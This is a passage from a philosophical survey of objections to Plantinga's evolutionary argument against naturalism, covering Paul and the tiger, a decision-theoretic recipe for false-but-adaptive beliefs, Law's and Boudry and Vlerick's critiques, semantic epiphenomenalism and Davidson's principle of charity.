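Marques Segundo also accuses Plantinga of begging the question. Suppose that a predator is nearby half the time, and that a creature believes one is nearby on 95 percent of the occasions when one is and 5 percent of the occasions when none is. When the creature has this belief, the probability that a predator is nearby is 0.95. For that probability to stay at 0.5, the creature would have to believe that a predator was nearby equally often whether or not one was. Its beliefs about predators would then be unreliable, so Marques Segundo concludes that Plantinga has assumed the unreliability he set out to prove.

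A defender can answer that Plantinga bases the figure on an argument that selection preserves whatever brain state produces the right movement, and that nothing in naturalism links such states to true beliefs. This answers the charge of begging the question but does not quite justify the 0.5. Having no reason to expect a belief to be true is different from having a reason to think it equally likely to be true or false, and Plantinga moves from the first to the second without argument.

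A defender could also answer that the 0.5 expresses uncertainty about which faculty the creature has. If we averaged over the 90 percent and 10 percent faculties in the example, we would expect as many false alarms as correct ones without assuming that the creature is unreliable, so this answer does not beg the question either. But it no longer treats the beliefs as independent, so the figure of 10<sup>-58</sup> does not follow. To keep that figure, a defender needs a positive reason to think that each brain state acquires its content independently of the others.

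The defender can also assign no value to P(R|N&E) and call it inscrutable. Plantinga allows this option throughout, and it avoids every objection to his figures. The defender must then show that a naturalist should distrust her faculties merely because she cannot estimate how likely they were to be reliable.

Marques Segundo thinks a biologist would approach the question differently. Selection needs variation, so he imagines a population in which some creatures form true beliefs more than 90 percent of the time, some half the time, and some less often than that. An unreliable kind might prevail, but that possibility doesn't make the outcome probable. Colour vision isn't necessary for survival either, and nobody concludes that it probably did not evolve. He asks Plantinga for an optimality model, which compares the available strategies, allows for constraints such as the energy each one uses,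 and works out which leaves the most offspring. He admits that those who think evolution favours reliable minds should provide one too. Plantinga could refuse the request if the truth of a belief made no difference to behaviour, because the three kinds of creature would then do equally well. If truth does make a difference, the estimated probability of reliable minds has to include its advantages and disadvantages, which could move that estimate well above or below one half.

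## Can false beliefs guide action as well as true ones?

If animals' beliefs help cause their actions, we would expect animals with false beliefs to do the wrong things and die. In his 1993 book, Plantinga replied that beliefs produce actions only in combination with desires. A man might go to the kitchen because he wants a beer, but he might equally go there if he had given up drinking and wrongly believed that it was the only room in the house without beer.

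### Paul and the tiger

Plantinga imagines Paul, a prehistoric hominid who sees a hungry tiger approaching and runs away, which is probably the best thing he can do. We would assume that Paul wants to live and believes the tiger will eat him, but Plantinga suggests several other belief-desire pairs that would also make him run. Paul might take the tiger for a big, friendly cat and want to pet it, but believe that the best way to pet it is to run away from it. He might like the idea of being eaten but think this tiger is unlikely to eat him, and run off to find one that is more likely to. Or he might think he is about to run a 1,600-metre race and that the tiger's appearance is the starting signal.

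Plantinga recognised a problem with this. It is easy to invent false beliefs that would explain one action, but much harder to see how most of a creature's beliefs could be false while its behaviour in general remained adaptive. If Paul believes that he can get hold of things by running away from them, he will escape the tiger, but he will also run away from fruit when he is hungry, and so will starve.

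Plantinga answers by giving Paul one mistake that he makes about everything. Paul might think that everything is conscious, or that all plants and animals are witches, and include the mistake whenever he refers to a thing. He then has beliefs such as "that witch is good to eat" and "that witch will eat me if I give it a chance". He attributes the right properties to the right things, so he eats the fruit and runs from the tiger. But there are no witches, so his beliefs are false. Plantinga concludes that our ancestors' adaptive behaviour is "at best a third-rate reason" for thinking that our beliefs are mostly true.

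### An exact version

Decision theory offers a general recipe for producing Pauls. It represents beliefs by credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1, and desires by utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad an outcome would be. If P(s) is a person's credence that the world is in state s, and U(a,s) is the utility of doing act a in that state, then the expected utility of the act is

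EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a,s)

where the sum runs over all the states. The person chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

Now replace P with any other set of credences P′ that has the same support, meaning that it gives a probability above zero to exactly the same states. Then adjust the utilities to compensate:

U′(a,s) = U(a,s) × P(s)/P′(s)

When we multiply U′(a,s) by P′(s), the new credence cancels out and leaves P(s) × U(a,s). Every act therefore keeps its old expected utility, so every choice stays the same.

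Suppose that the probability of a tiger nearby is 0.9. One Paul has that credence, and another has a credence of 0.1. For the accurate Paul, fleeing is worth −1 whether or not there is a tiger. Staying is worth −100 if there is one and +5 if there isn't, since he can go on eating. We get the mistaken Paul's utilities by multiplying the accurate Paul's by 9 in the state with a tiger and by 1/9 in the state without one.

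| | Tiger nearby | No tiger | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate Paul: credence | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Accurate Paul: fleeing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Accurate Paul: staying | −100 | +5 | −89.5 |
| Mistaken Paul: credence | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Mistaken Paul: fleeing | −9 | −1/9 | −1 |
| Mistaken Paul: staying | −900 | +5/9 | −89.5 |

The mistaken Paul's figure for staying is (0.1 × −900) + (0.9 × 5/9) = −90 + 0.5 = −89.5. Both men run, and they would also agree about climbing a tree or throwing a stone, because the same two multipliers apply to any act. In this respect the recipe is better than Plantinga's stories, which need a new desire for each new action.

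The mistaken Paul's desires are peculiar, though. He minds a run 81 times as much when there is a tiger nearby as when there isn't, even if the run is equally tiring. Decision theorists call such utilities state-dependent. If we could assume that he valued certain prizes equally in both states, we could work out his credences from the bets he accepted. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that a person's choices determine a unique set of credences only if we first assume which outcomes have the same value for that person in every state, and that different assumptions can lead to different credences.

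Even if the two Pauls make the same choices, they may not believe the same thing. Edward Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, holds that two descriptions of an agent can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. Plantinga needs something like this to be true, because if Paul's beliefs were nothing more than the choices he would make, no fact would make the mistaken Paul's beliefs false.

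### What evidence does to the mistaken Paul

Suppose both Pauls hear a growl, and both know that the probability of hearing one is 0.9 if a tiger is nearby and 0.1 if not. The accurate Paul's credence in a tiger rises from 0.9 to about 0.99, and the mistaken Paul's rises from 0.1 to 0.5. They still make the same choice. Fleeing and staying are now worth about −1 and −98.7 to the accurate Paul, and about −4.6 and −449.7 to the mistaken one. The second pair of numbers is just the first pair multiplied by about 4.6, which can't change which act comes out ahead. The same holds for any evidence e, as long as the Pauls agree on how probable each state makes it:

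EU′(a|e) = EU(a|e) × P(e)/P′(e)

But the evidence also corrects the mistaken Paul. After a second growl his credence rises to 0.9, the accurate Paul's starting credence, and after a third it is about 0.99. He still has his strange desires, but no longer holds the false belief. He is a poor example of an unreliable mind because he learned from experience despite a bad starting point.

The mistaken Paul stays in error only if he also misreads the evidence. Suppose deer are grazing calmly nearby, and each minute of this is nine times as likely if there is no tiger as if there is one. After three minutes, the accurate Paul's credence in a tiger has fallen to about 0.01. Staying is better than fleeing once his credence drops below about 0.06, so he goes on eating. A mistaken Paul who learns nothing from the deer still has a credence of 0.1, so he still runs.

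The two will agree again if we let the mistaken Paul's desires depend on what he has observed as well as on the state of the world, and multiply each utility by P(s,e)/P′(s,e), the ratio of the two credences in that state and evidence together. This works however badly he misreads the evidence, but it needs a separate correction for every combination of state and evidence he might encounter. Each correction contains the probability he has got wrong, so his desires must already include whatever he fails to learn about tigers.

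A defender of Plantinga can point out that natural selection does build information into desires. We like sweet food without needing any belief about how much energy it contains. Selection could plausibly do this for something our ancestors dealt with over thousands of generations, but it can't have adjusted anyone's desires to a situation that none of their ancestors faced.

### False beliefs in new situations

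Law (2009), in *Plantinga's Belief-Cum-Desire Argument Refuted*, grants that many pairs of false beliefs and odd desires could produce any given adaptive action. He denies that this makes unreliable faculties likely, because a faculty keeps producing beliefs and the creature has to survive acting on all of them.

He imagines two hominids who notice that others live if they eat and die if they stop. One reasons inductively and concludes that eating will keep him alive. The other reasons counter-inductively, expecting the opposite of what he has observed, and concludes that eating will kill him. If the second hominid wants to die, he eats, and so far Plantinga seems to be right. Then both notice that those who hunt and forage get food and the others go without. The counter-inductive hominid concludes that he will get food only if he does not hunt. He wants food because he thinks it will kill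 him, so he stays at home and starves.

His death wish cancels out one backwards belief but not two in a row. With a third, he would act correctly again, because he would do whatever he thought would prevent him from hunting. A desire to live would help only with the chains of reasoning where the death wish fails, so neither desire suits a creature that reasons in chains of different lengths.

Law finds the same problem with faulty reasoning and faulty memory. Affirming the consequent is the fallacy of inferring P from "if P then Q" and Q. A hominid prone to it will sometimes conclude that jumping from a great height is safe and sometimes that it isn't. A death wish would stop him from jumping when he thinks it is safe, but would make him jump when he thinks it will kill him. If his memory turns true beliefs into false ones, the desires that keep him safe now would have been fatal when he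 still believed the truth.

Plantinga has a better chance with perception, because perceptual errors can be systematic. If Paul sees a rabbit whenever a tiger is there, he only needs to fear rabbits to escape. (Some philosophers would say that a state which tigers cause and which makes Paul flee is a belief about tigers.) Law replies with a more complicated task. To reach some food, you must crawl along a narrow ledge and leap over a poisonous snake at the moment when a companion distracts it. Law invents false beliefs that would get you across. You might believe that a little man will give you a tickle stick if you walk carefully along a white line and jump after 15 seconds, and that eating the stick is the best way to get tickled. But the next day the food is on the far side of a chasm, and someone has to lay a tree trunk across it. If you still had yesterday's beliefs and the same desire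 to be tickled, you would walk off the edge.

Law says that no set of desires could make affirming the consequent adaptive. This is right if desires are standing wishes, such as to live, to die or to be tickled, but too strong if desires may vary with every state and every piece of evidence. In that case, the formula for state-dependent utilities gives desires that would make the fallacy adaptive, and Plantinga could use it to show that a creature with such desires is possible. But his argument is about probability, so he would also need selection to produce such finely adjusted desires about as readily as it produces reliable faculties and a plain desire to live, and he gives no reason to think it would.

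Excessive caution is a more realistic source of false beliefs than a longing to be tickled. Lemos (2003), in *A Defense of Naturalistic Naturalized Epistemology*, considers a species of bird that believes danger is present whenever it hears anything other than birdsong. Most of these beliefs may be false, but the birds will manage if they have enough quiet time to feed and mate. Lemos's main answer is that human beings plainly know things, so our faculties can't be like the birds'. This won't persuade anyone who is wondering whether we know things. His better answer is that a mutant with fewer false alarms would go on eating while its rivals fled.

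The birds also need not have false beliefs. The accurate Paul flees whenever he thinks the chance of a tiger is above about 6 percent. A bird with similar preferences and accurate credences would often flee unnecessarily without ever believing that danger was present. When one mistake is much more harmful than another, natural selection can adjust the level of risk at which an animal acts without changing the animal's estimate of the risk.

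### How false is a belief about witches?

The philosopher Evan Fales had made an objection like Law's using a story about a caveman called Freddy, which Lemos quotes. Freddy is carrying a heavy rock that he believes is light and soft. He nearly steps on a puff adder, and because he also believes that light, soft things are fatal to adders, he drops the rock on it and survives. Then he meets an angry warthog. He believes that dancing on something light deters warthogs, so he climbs onto the rock and dances.

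Plantinga replied in 2002 with a more careful version of the witches. The members of a tribe believe that God created everything, and they can refer to things only by descriptions such as "the tiger creature approaching me". Plantinga assumes Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions, on which "The tallest man in Boston is wise" means that there is exactly one tallest man in Boston and he is wise. Similarly, "The tiger creature approaching me is dangerous" means that exactly one tiger created by God is approaching me and it is dangerous. If there is no God, there is no such tiger and the belief is false, but the tribe still runs at the right moment.

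This avoids Freddy's fate, and Law says that he has not refuted the version in which everything is conscious. People who believe in witches can reason as well as anyone, because the witches appear in every premise and conclusion and don't affect which conclusions follow from which premises. They could plan how to cross the ledge one day and the chasm the next. But they succeed because they are right about other things, such as where the snake is, how wide the ledge is and when to jump.

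Russell's theory also counts against Plantinga. If exactly one tiger created by God is approaching and it is dangerous, it follows that a tiger is approaching and that something dangerous is approaching. Both conclusions are true. Plantinga supposes that his creatures reason, so it would be strange if they never drew such simple conclusions. He prevents this only by stipulating that all their beliefs contain one of the faulty descriptions.

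Plantinga anticipated the objection that the tribe's beliefs are loosely accurate, and he replied by imagining a stranger tribe. Its members attribute witches to things where we attribute properties. Where we would say that something is red, for example, they would say that it has a particular witch. Plantinga says that these beliefs would not be even loosely accurate, since they could not possibly be true, but they would still lead to adaptive behaviour.

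He is entitled to call these beliefs false, but the tribe needs a different witch for every property that matters to its survival, and must attribute each witch exactly when we would attribute the corresponding property. We could translate what its members say word for word and use it to find ripe apples. Anyone who favors charitable interpretation will say that their name for the witch they attribute to red things means "red".

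A naturalist who came to suspect that her own mind was like this would have a reason to doubt her views about what things fundamentally are, but hardly any reason to doubt that there was a tiger in front of her. Plantinga might be content with that, since naturalism is itself a view about what things fundamentally are. But he set out to show much more, namely that she has a reason to distrust all her beliefs.

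### Were such beliefs available?

Fitelson and Sober's objection that selection acts only on variants that actually occur applies to Plantinga's witch example as much as to his example of Paul. They imagine Plantinga replying that our ancestors did have beliefs about witches, or other systems of useful false beliefs, for selection to act on. They see no reason to think anyone could successfully defend this claim about the past.

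Plantinga points out that religious belief is nearly universal, and that naturalists consider it false but adaptive. In his 2002 reply he names the biologist E. O. Wilson and the philosopher Michael Ruse as examples. A naturalist who agrees with Wilson and Ruse can hardly say that useful false beliefs were unavailable, since on their view one large family of such beliefs has spread around the world.

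Naturalists accept that some adaptive beliefs, such as beliefs in gods and spirits, are false. But people who hold these beliefs also have many ordinary beliefs about trees, tigers and the weather, and Plantinga needs a mistake that affects nearly all adaptive beliefs. Lemos doubts that our early ancestors could have made such a mistake. Their beliefs were probably more like "that's dangerous", "that's food" and "that's a possible mate". The word "that" picks out a thing without describing it, so the belief can be true whatever the speaker thinks about witches or God. Lemos adds that thinking of something as God's creation is too sophisticated for the earliest humans. Plantinga could answer that thinking of everything as alive is much less sophisticated, but an animist who thinks "that's dangerous" about a tiger still has a true belief.

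Law also asks how a systematic error would evolve. He imagines a creature that perceives the shapes of objects accurately but is regularly wrong about where they are. The most obvious way to get such a creature is to start with one that perceives both correctly, add a mechanism that shifts the apparent positions, and change its desires to compensate. Since the original creature already behaved adaptively, Law sees no advantage in these changes.

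A harmless error could still spread if it were genetically linked to something useful, as anaemia is to malaria resistance. This is a good reason to expect some errors in evolved minds, but it does not make it likely that those errors affect most of a creature's beliefs, or that compensating desires happened to spread at the same time.

### Creatures that already depend on beliefs

Plantinga also argues that survival doesn't require "true belief, or even belief at all". To escape predators and find food, he says, an animal only needs something in its body that tracks the relevant features of its surroundings and connects properly with its muscles.

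Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, accept that bacteria thrive without beliefs. They object that Plantinga moves from this to the different claim that creatures whose beliefs do direct their actions can manage with false ones. They argue that he overlooks adaptive path dependency, the way a lineage's earlier evolution limits its later options. Most organisms live well without wings, but a bird that depends on flight still needs working ones. Similarly, they think that once a lineage relies on beliefs to direct its actions, those beliefs need to be roughly true in the situations that matter for its survival.

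Boudry and Vlerick are right that we can learn nothing from belief-free organisms about what false beliefs would do to an animal that acts on its beliefs. But the comparison with wings does not by itself show that false beliefs are like damaged wings. Plantinga's tribe relies on its beliefs as much as we rely on ours, and it survives. To show that false beliefs usually do harm, Boudry and Vlerick need cases like Freddy and the counter-inductive hominid. Those cases support only their modest conclusion that beliefs should be approximately true where survival is at stake. The belief that a witch is about to eat you may well be true enough to meet that standard.

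Plantinga could also answer by appealing to semantic epiphenomenalism, the view that the content of beliefs doesn't affect behaviour, since it implies that no lineage has come to rely on that content. Boudry and Vlerick cite Fales's point that the machinery for forming beliefs uses a lot of energy, and so is unlikely to have evolved without affecting behaviour. This is a good argument that the machinery affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that the content of the beliefs does.

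Law notes that *Content and Natural Selection* (2011) leaves out the argument from belief-desire pairs, and he suggests that Plantinga may have come to see its failings. Plantinga did not need it, since by his own figures P(R|N&E) is below one half even if minds are certain to be reliable whenever content affects behaviour. According to a review of *Naturalism Defeated?*, the collection Beilby edited, Fales and the philosophers William Ramsey and Jerry Fodor each argued there that Plantinga had not shown reliable minds to be improbable. Plantinga replied to all three by asking how a naturalist can explain a belief's content having any effect on behaviour.

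## Could what a belief says be irrelevant to what it causes?

Plantinga's question to his critics comes from treating a belief as a structure in the brain. In *Naturalism vs. Evolution*, his example is his own belief that naturalism is all the rage these days. He supposes that the neurons that make up this belief, connected and firing in the same way, had instead carried the content that nobody believes naturalism nowadays. He thinks the same impulses would still have travelled down the same nerves, and he would have moved in the same way. The belief's content then seems to contribute nothing to his behaviour, as semantic epiphenomenalism holds.

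Plantinga illustrates this with a comparison that Boudry and Vlerick discuss. A ball that someone got for a birthday breaks a window, but not by virtue of being a birthday present. A ball that nobody had given to anyone would have done the same damage, and a stuffed animal given as a present probably would not. In his answer to Draper, Plantinga gives a rough test for the phrase "by virtue of", which is that one event causes another by virtue of having some property if it would not have done so without that property. The ball's weight passes this test, but its being a present fails, and Plantinga thinks that a belief's content fails too.

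Plantinga also appeals to opinion in the field, citing the philosopher Robert Cummins, who in 1989 called semantic epiphenomenalism the "received view". But in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche*, Bogdan (1989) wrote that if the philosophy of mind had a dogma, it was the opposite idea, that "semantics runs the psyche". Neither remark settles much, so Plantinga's case depends on the thought experiment in which a belief's content changes while the neurons stay the same.

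### Can content change while the brain stays the same?

A materialist can reply that nobody could carry out this swap, even in imagination. If having a certain content just is having certain neural properties, then the same neural properties always come with the same content. Asking about the swap is like asking what a glass of water would do if it had the same molecules but were not water. Plantinga raises this objection himself and calls it sensible.

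Boudry and Vlerick go further and call the swap incoherent for anyone who thinks a difference in content requires a physical difference. They report that Plantinga answered in 2011 by defending reasoning about impossible situations, such as what would follow if 2 were greater than 3. They find this defense strange, but it has some merit, since mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions whenever they prove something by contradiction. Still, the swap was supposed to persuade materialists, and they have no reason to share Plantinga's view of what would happen in a situation they consider impossible.

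The reply does not help every naturalist. Some hold that neural properties cause content through laws of nature, and those laws might have been different, so the swap is at least possible. Content may also depend partly on a creature's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet like ours whose lakes contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. Someone there might have a brain that matches yours but beliefs about that liquid instead of water. The content differs although the brains match, but this gives Plantinga's argument little support, because that person's belief that the lake is full is as true as yours.

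### Reductive and non-reductive materialism

Plantinga does not need the swap, because he has a second argument that grants materialists their view of content. According to reductive materialism, the property of having a certain content is identical with some combination of neural properties. *Naturalism vs. Evolution* suggests a combination of this form, where each P is a neural property:

(P1 & P7 & P28 & …) or (P3 & P17 & …) or (P8 & P83 & P107 & …) or …

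The alternatives allow different brains to hold the same belief in different ways. On this view, content helps to cause behaviour because neural properties do. Plantinga accepts that, but says that the truth of the content still makes no difference. The neural properties move the body in the same way, so he concludes that they are equally adaptive, whether the belief is true or false.

Non-reductive materialism holds that content is a further property that appears when a neural structure becomes complex enough. It depends on the neural properties but is not identical with them. Plantinga makes the same argument about this view, and on both views it leads him to estimate that each belief has a probability of one half of being true.

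Plantinga considers an objection that he credits to the philosopher Tom Crisp. The objection is that if a belief helped a creature's ancestors survive, surely the best explanation is that the belief was true. Plantinga answers that the belief's neural properties caused the useful behaviour, and that this completely explains the survival.

Boudry and Vlerick show what is wrong with this answer. Suppose an early hominid believes that a mushroom is not poisonous. His brain state will make him eat it whether he is right or wrong, as Plantinga says. But if he is wrong, eating it will kill him. So a brain state that causes the same behaviour in two situations can be adaptive in one and fatal in the other.

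Plantinga could reply that he is asking about behaviour we already know to be adaptive. The hominid ate and was well fed, and we want to know what he believed. The mushroom example doesn't settle this, because in it we assume that the state that makes him eat has the content we would expect. The table shows how much depends on that assumption.

| Content of the state that makes him eat | Mushroom safe: he is fed | Mushroom poisonous: he dies |
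|---|---|---|
| This mushroom is safe | True | False |
| This mushroom is poisonous | False | True |
| I am climbing a rock face | False | False |

The survivors have true beliefs if the first row is right and false beliefs if the second is. If the third is right, everyone has false beliefs. The hominid moves the same way in every row, so whether selection favours true beliefs depends on what connects a particular content with a particular brain state.

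### The alligator in the bathtub

Draper cannot say that content is a set of neural properties, because his sensible naturalism denies it. He thinks people have natural but irreducibly "first-person" properties, such as being in pain, which their owner knows about in a way nobody else can. In his view, beliefs can have content only because these properties exist. He argues that if beliefs affect behaviour by virtue of their content, creatures are much more likely to survive when most of their beliefs are true.

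Draper imagines finding an alligator in his bathtub. He might survive by believing that it is a beautiful mermaid and that beautiful mermaids are dangerous. But most of the false beliefs he could have would serve him badly, such as that the tub is empty, that the alligator is gentle, or that he could easily overpower it.

Plantinga answers with a creature in the same tub who believes he is sitting under a tree eating mangoes. The brain structure that has this content also sends impulses to his muscles, and he leaps out. Plantinga supposes that laws of nature determine which content goes with which neural properties. He thinks God would have arranged for these laws to produce mostly true beliefs, but he sees nothing in naturalism to suggest that they would match useful behaviour with true content. He insists that the example meets Draper's condition, because the creature would not have leaped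 if his belief had had different content.

This passes Plantinga's rough test, but only because the laws never allow the neural properties to occur without the belief about mangoes. When we say that a man went to the fridge because he believed there was beer in it, we mean something stronger, that his belief and his desire for a beer made going to the fridge sensible. A belief about eating mangoes under a tree does not make leaping sensible unless the creature also has some peculiar desire about trees or mangoes.

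Draper evidently means the stronger sense, since a man who thinks his tub is empty will get into it only if he acts in ways that make sense given what he believes. If content affects behaviour in this way, Plantinga has to bring back the odd desires that caused so many problems for the example of Paul and the tiger. If content affects behaviour only in the weaker way, Draper's argument from survival fails. So Plantinga has found a gap in Draper's definition, but he hasn't shown that false beliefs would aid survival as well as true ones on the view Draper meant to defend. Draper still needs some reason to expect that the contents of creatures' beliefs will make sense of what they do.

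### Does Plantinga assume that materialism is false?

Feng objects that Plantinga's argument assumes an anti-materialist view of content and so begs the question against materialists. He raises the same objection to the claim that truth and adaptiveness are unrelated.

In his 2006 paper *Against Materialism*, Plantinga argues that a neural event can no more have content than the number seven can weigh five pounds. He starts from Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, so that we could walk inside. We would find parts pushing one another but nothing to explain a perception. Plantinga says that we could likewise measure the number, connections and firing rates of neurons as precisely as we liked without finding a hint of what a belief is about.

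For a materialist, what a brain state is about may depend on its connections with other things. Similarly, you cannot discover which door a key opens by measuring the key, because that depends on the locks. Someone who finds the idea of neural content absurd may grant it for the sake of argument but still picture the content as attached to the neurons from outside, so that it could just as well have been anything else. *Plantinga on Materialism and Intentionality* (2011) argues that Plantinga gives no good reason to think that physical interactions cannot determine what a thought is about.

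Plantinga answers the suggestion about connections by distinguishing between indicating something and believing it. Smoke indicates fire, and a certain pattern of firing in a frog's brain indicates a passing fly. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that point down towards magnetic north, and so towards the oxygen-poor water the bacteria need. Structures in our own bodies track blood temperature and salt. None of these involves belief, so he concludes that a creature could survive by means of good indicators and still believe something quite different.

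Plantinga is right that a thermostat has no beliefs about the temperature, but it doesn't follow that the content of real beliefs has nothing to do with what they indicate. Indication might be one of several things that together give a belief its content, in which case a thermostat could indicate the temperature without having beliefs about it.

Besides the mill argument, Plantinga examined particular naturalist theories of content, including Fred Dretske's, which starts from indication. Plantinga objects that it cannot distinguish logically equivalent beliefs. For instance, no one could believe that a figure has three sides without also believing that it has three angles. This is a serious fault in a complete theory of content, but a theory with this fault might still be right that beliefs about tigers have something to do with tigers.

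Another was Ruth Millikan's teleosemantics, which explains content by biological function. Roughly, what a state is about depends on how it helped the creature's ancestors. Millikan replied that Plantinga had severely misread her (exapologist, 2012, *Millikan's Reply to Plantinga*). Feng defends an improved version of teleosemantics, on which true beliefs are more likely to be adaptive, at least simple ones about physical objects in human surroundings.

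Feng's charge seems fair against the original swap but only partly fair against the later argument. Plantinga may ask materialists how content gets attached to brain states, and many of them would admit they have no finished theory. But he can't conclude from this alone that true and false contents are equally likely.

### Law's conceptual constraints

A naturalist may not need a complete theory of what gives a belief its content. In *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, Law argues that it is enough if the behaviour a belief produces partly determines its content. He calls such connections between content and behaviour conceptual constraints, because he thinks we can recognise them by reflecting on what it is to have a belief.

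He illustrates the idea with a points system for two invented contents, MC1 and MC2. A brain state has one of these contents if it scores at least 30 points for that content.

| Property of the brain state | Points for MC1 | Points for MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: causes one kind of useful behaviour | +20 | −12 |
| B: has no link with behaviour | +15 | 0 |
| C: causes another kind of useful behaviour | +20 | 0 |
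| D: causes one kind of harmful behaviour | −12 | +20 |
| E: has no link with behaviour | 0 | +15 |
| F: causes another kind of harmful behaviour | 0 | +20 |

A state with A and B scores 35 for MC1 and so has that content. A state with B and C, or with A and C, also has it, so no single property is essential. One piece of behaviour isn't enough to determine the content either. A state with every property except C causes one of the useful kinds of behaviour, but it scores 23 for MC1 and 43 for MC2.

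Suppose selection acts on these states. Creatures whose states have A and C do well, and those states score 40 for MC1. Creatures whose states have D and F do badly, and theirs score 40 for MC2. Over time MC1 becomes more common, although selection acts only on behaviour. Law includes B and E to show that he isn't reducing content to behaviour. These could be features that no account in terms of causes and effects would capture.

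So far this shows only that selection can favour one content over another. To bring in truth, Law imagines a man who badly wants water and will die unless he walks five miles south to the only water he can reach. A certain brain state, combined with this desire, typically makes people walk five miles south. Law thinks this makes the state much more likely to be the belief that there is water five miles south than the belief that there is water five miles north, or that Paris is the capital of Bolivia. So if this state sends the man south, his belief is probably true and he lives, whereas if a different state sends him north, he probably believes falsely that there is water there, and he dies. The man who walks south may have no concept of miles or of south, and believe only that there is water "thataway", but that belief is also true.

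Even if semantic epiphenomenalism is correct and the man's neural properties alone cause him to walk, selection still preserves brain states that send thirsty people towards water. If a state has the content that water lies that way partly because it sends thirsty people towards water, then selection preserves true beliefs along with those states.

A coin-sorting machine drops coins into different tubes according to their diameter. A coin's value has no effect on where it falls, but all the coins in a tube have the same value because value goes with diameter. Plantinga says that if content causes nothing, truth is invisible to natural selection. Value is invisible to the machine in the same sense, so selection could still favor true beliefs if truth goes with the properties that affect behavior.

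This affects Plantinga's weighted average, which uses a probability of only 0.2 that minds are reliable if the content of beliefs has no effects. With his other figures unchanged, raising that number to about a third is enough to bring the total above one half. If Law's constraints raised it to 0.9, the total would be 0.9 no matter how likely semantic epiphenomenalism was.

Boudry and Vlerick accept Law's point and accuse Plantinga of "arbitrary content labelling", which means treating contents as tags that could be attached to any brain state. In their analogy, someone switches the labels on a calculator's 3 and 4 keys and claims that the keys now mean something different although the calculator gives the same results. But the labels never determined what the keys meant. The key now labelled "4" still works as a 3, so anyone who uses it to add 4 and 4 will get 6 and notice that something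 is wrong.

Engineers built the calculator to do arithmetic, so it can't show that an undesigned brain has any content. It does show that we can't interpret a working system however we please, and that our options narrow as the system does more. If a machine only adds, we can read every number on it as double the usual one, and 3 + 3 = 6 becomes 6 + 6 = 12, which is still correct. If it also multiplies, this reading fails, because 3 × 3 = 9 becomes 6 × 6 = 18. Similarly, the more purposes a creature uses its beliefs for, the fewer ways there are to interpret them. Some of the remaining interpretations may also be true, as with "thataway".

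### What a defender can still ask

Law assumes that the man in his example wants water. But a desire is also a brain state, and a defender of Plantinga can ask what gives it that content. A man who wanted to avoid water and believed there was none to the south could take the same walk south. Law could say that behaviour limits desires too, since a state that makes people drink when they are dehydrated and stop when they have had enough is hardly a desire to avoid water. That seems right, but Boudry and Vlerick admit that contrived cases remain, such as a person whose internal compass is exactly reversed. He could believe that the water is to the north, walk south while believing he was going north, and still find the water.

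A more basic question is whether the constraints exist. Law only suggests that they do, though he says that the view is widespread and that many of us find it intuitively obvious. The defender can reply that the intuition shows only that behaviour is good evidence of what people believe, just as spots are good evidence of measles but aren't what makes someone have it. If so, we can rely on behaviour only because we already think that people's beliefs usually make sense of their actions, and we can't assume this about Plantinga's imaginary creatures. Law needs behaviour to be part of what makes a belief the belief it is.

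Materialists have some reason to think that a belief's content depends partly on how the belief affects behaviour. On their view, the content of a brain state must depend on physical facts about it, such as its wiring, its usual causes, its effects and its history. It would be surprising if its effects on behaviour played no part. Sensible naturalism gives less support to this claim, because it allows laws of nature that could, as far as anyone can tell, link any content to any brain state. A naturalist who accepts such laws has to explain why those links would satisfy Law's constraints.

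The defender can also reply that the constraints may apply only to some beliefs. Feng claims a link between truth and adaptiveness only for simple beliefs about physical objects. Plantinga says that even if survival did make everyday beliefs likely to be true, this would not extend to philosophy or abstract science, since hardly anyone needs to prove Gödel's theorems in order to survive and reproduce. Law's example works because the man's belief leads directly to a walk, and because he dies if it is false. Many beliefs lead directly to behaviour but are not fatal if false. Someone who thinks that the stars are holes in the sky may say so, draw pictures of it and teach it to his children. All this behaviour may help to give his belief its content, but holding the false belief doesn't make it harder for him to find water.

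## Must creatures that act successfully believe mostly truths?

Law claims only that behaviour helps to determine a belief's content. Two older theories tie content to behaviour much more closely. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language, held that nobody could have mostly false beliefs, however their mind came about. Success semantics defines a belief's truth condition as the condition under which actions based on it succeed, so a creature whose actions usually succeed could hardly be wrong about most of what it acts on. If either theory is right, Plantinga's imaginary creatures, who behave well but believe mostly falsehoods, are impossible or at least very unlikely.

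### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson asked how we could understand a speaker if we started with no knowledge of her language or beliefs, a task he called radical interpretation. Pritchard (2013), in *Davidson and Radical Skepticism*, illustrates the difficulty with the example of a speaker who utters a sentence near a rabbit. If we knew she believed a rabbit was there, we could guess what the sentence meant. But to find out what she believes, we need to know what her sentences mean.

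Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, the rule that correct interpretation must count most of a speaker's beliefs as true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence. Roughly, the first has us assume that the speaker is consistent, and the second that she is usually right about the things around her. If we can see a rabbit, we assume that she sees it too and translate her sentence as being about the rabbit, though we may change our minds later.

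Charity doesn't show that the speaker is right, because the interpreter judges truth by her own standards. Two people who both think that thunder is an angry god can understand each other. Davidson accepted this but denied that shared error could be the normal case. In 1983 he imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world, including what would make a speaker assent to any sentence. If she used our method of interpretation, she would find that most of our beliefs agreed with hers. Since all her beliefs are true, he concluded, most of ours must be true as well.

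Pritchard thinks this argument probably fails. We need charity because we don't know what causes a stranger's utterances. The omniscient interpreter does know, so it is unclear why she would need it. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig imagined an "omnignorant" interpreter, who is mostly wrong about the world. If she could understand us only by finding that we mostly agreed with her, most of our beliefs would be false. Davidson could exclude her by showing that nobody can be mostly wrong, but that is what he was trying to prove.

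Plantinga has a different objection, to Davidson's inference from what an omniscient being would believe about us to what is true of us. The inference seems to need the premise that anything such a being would believe is true. But an omniscient being would believe that an omniscient being exists, so the premise implies that one does, which a naturalist could not accept.

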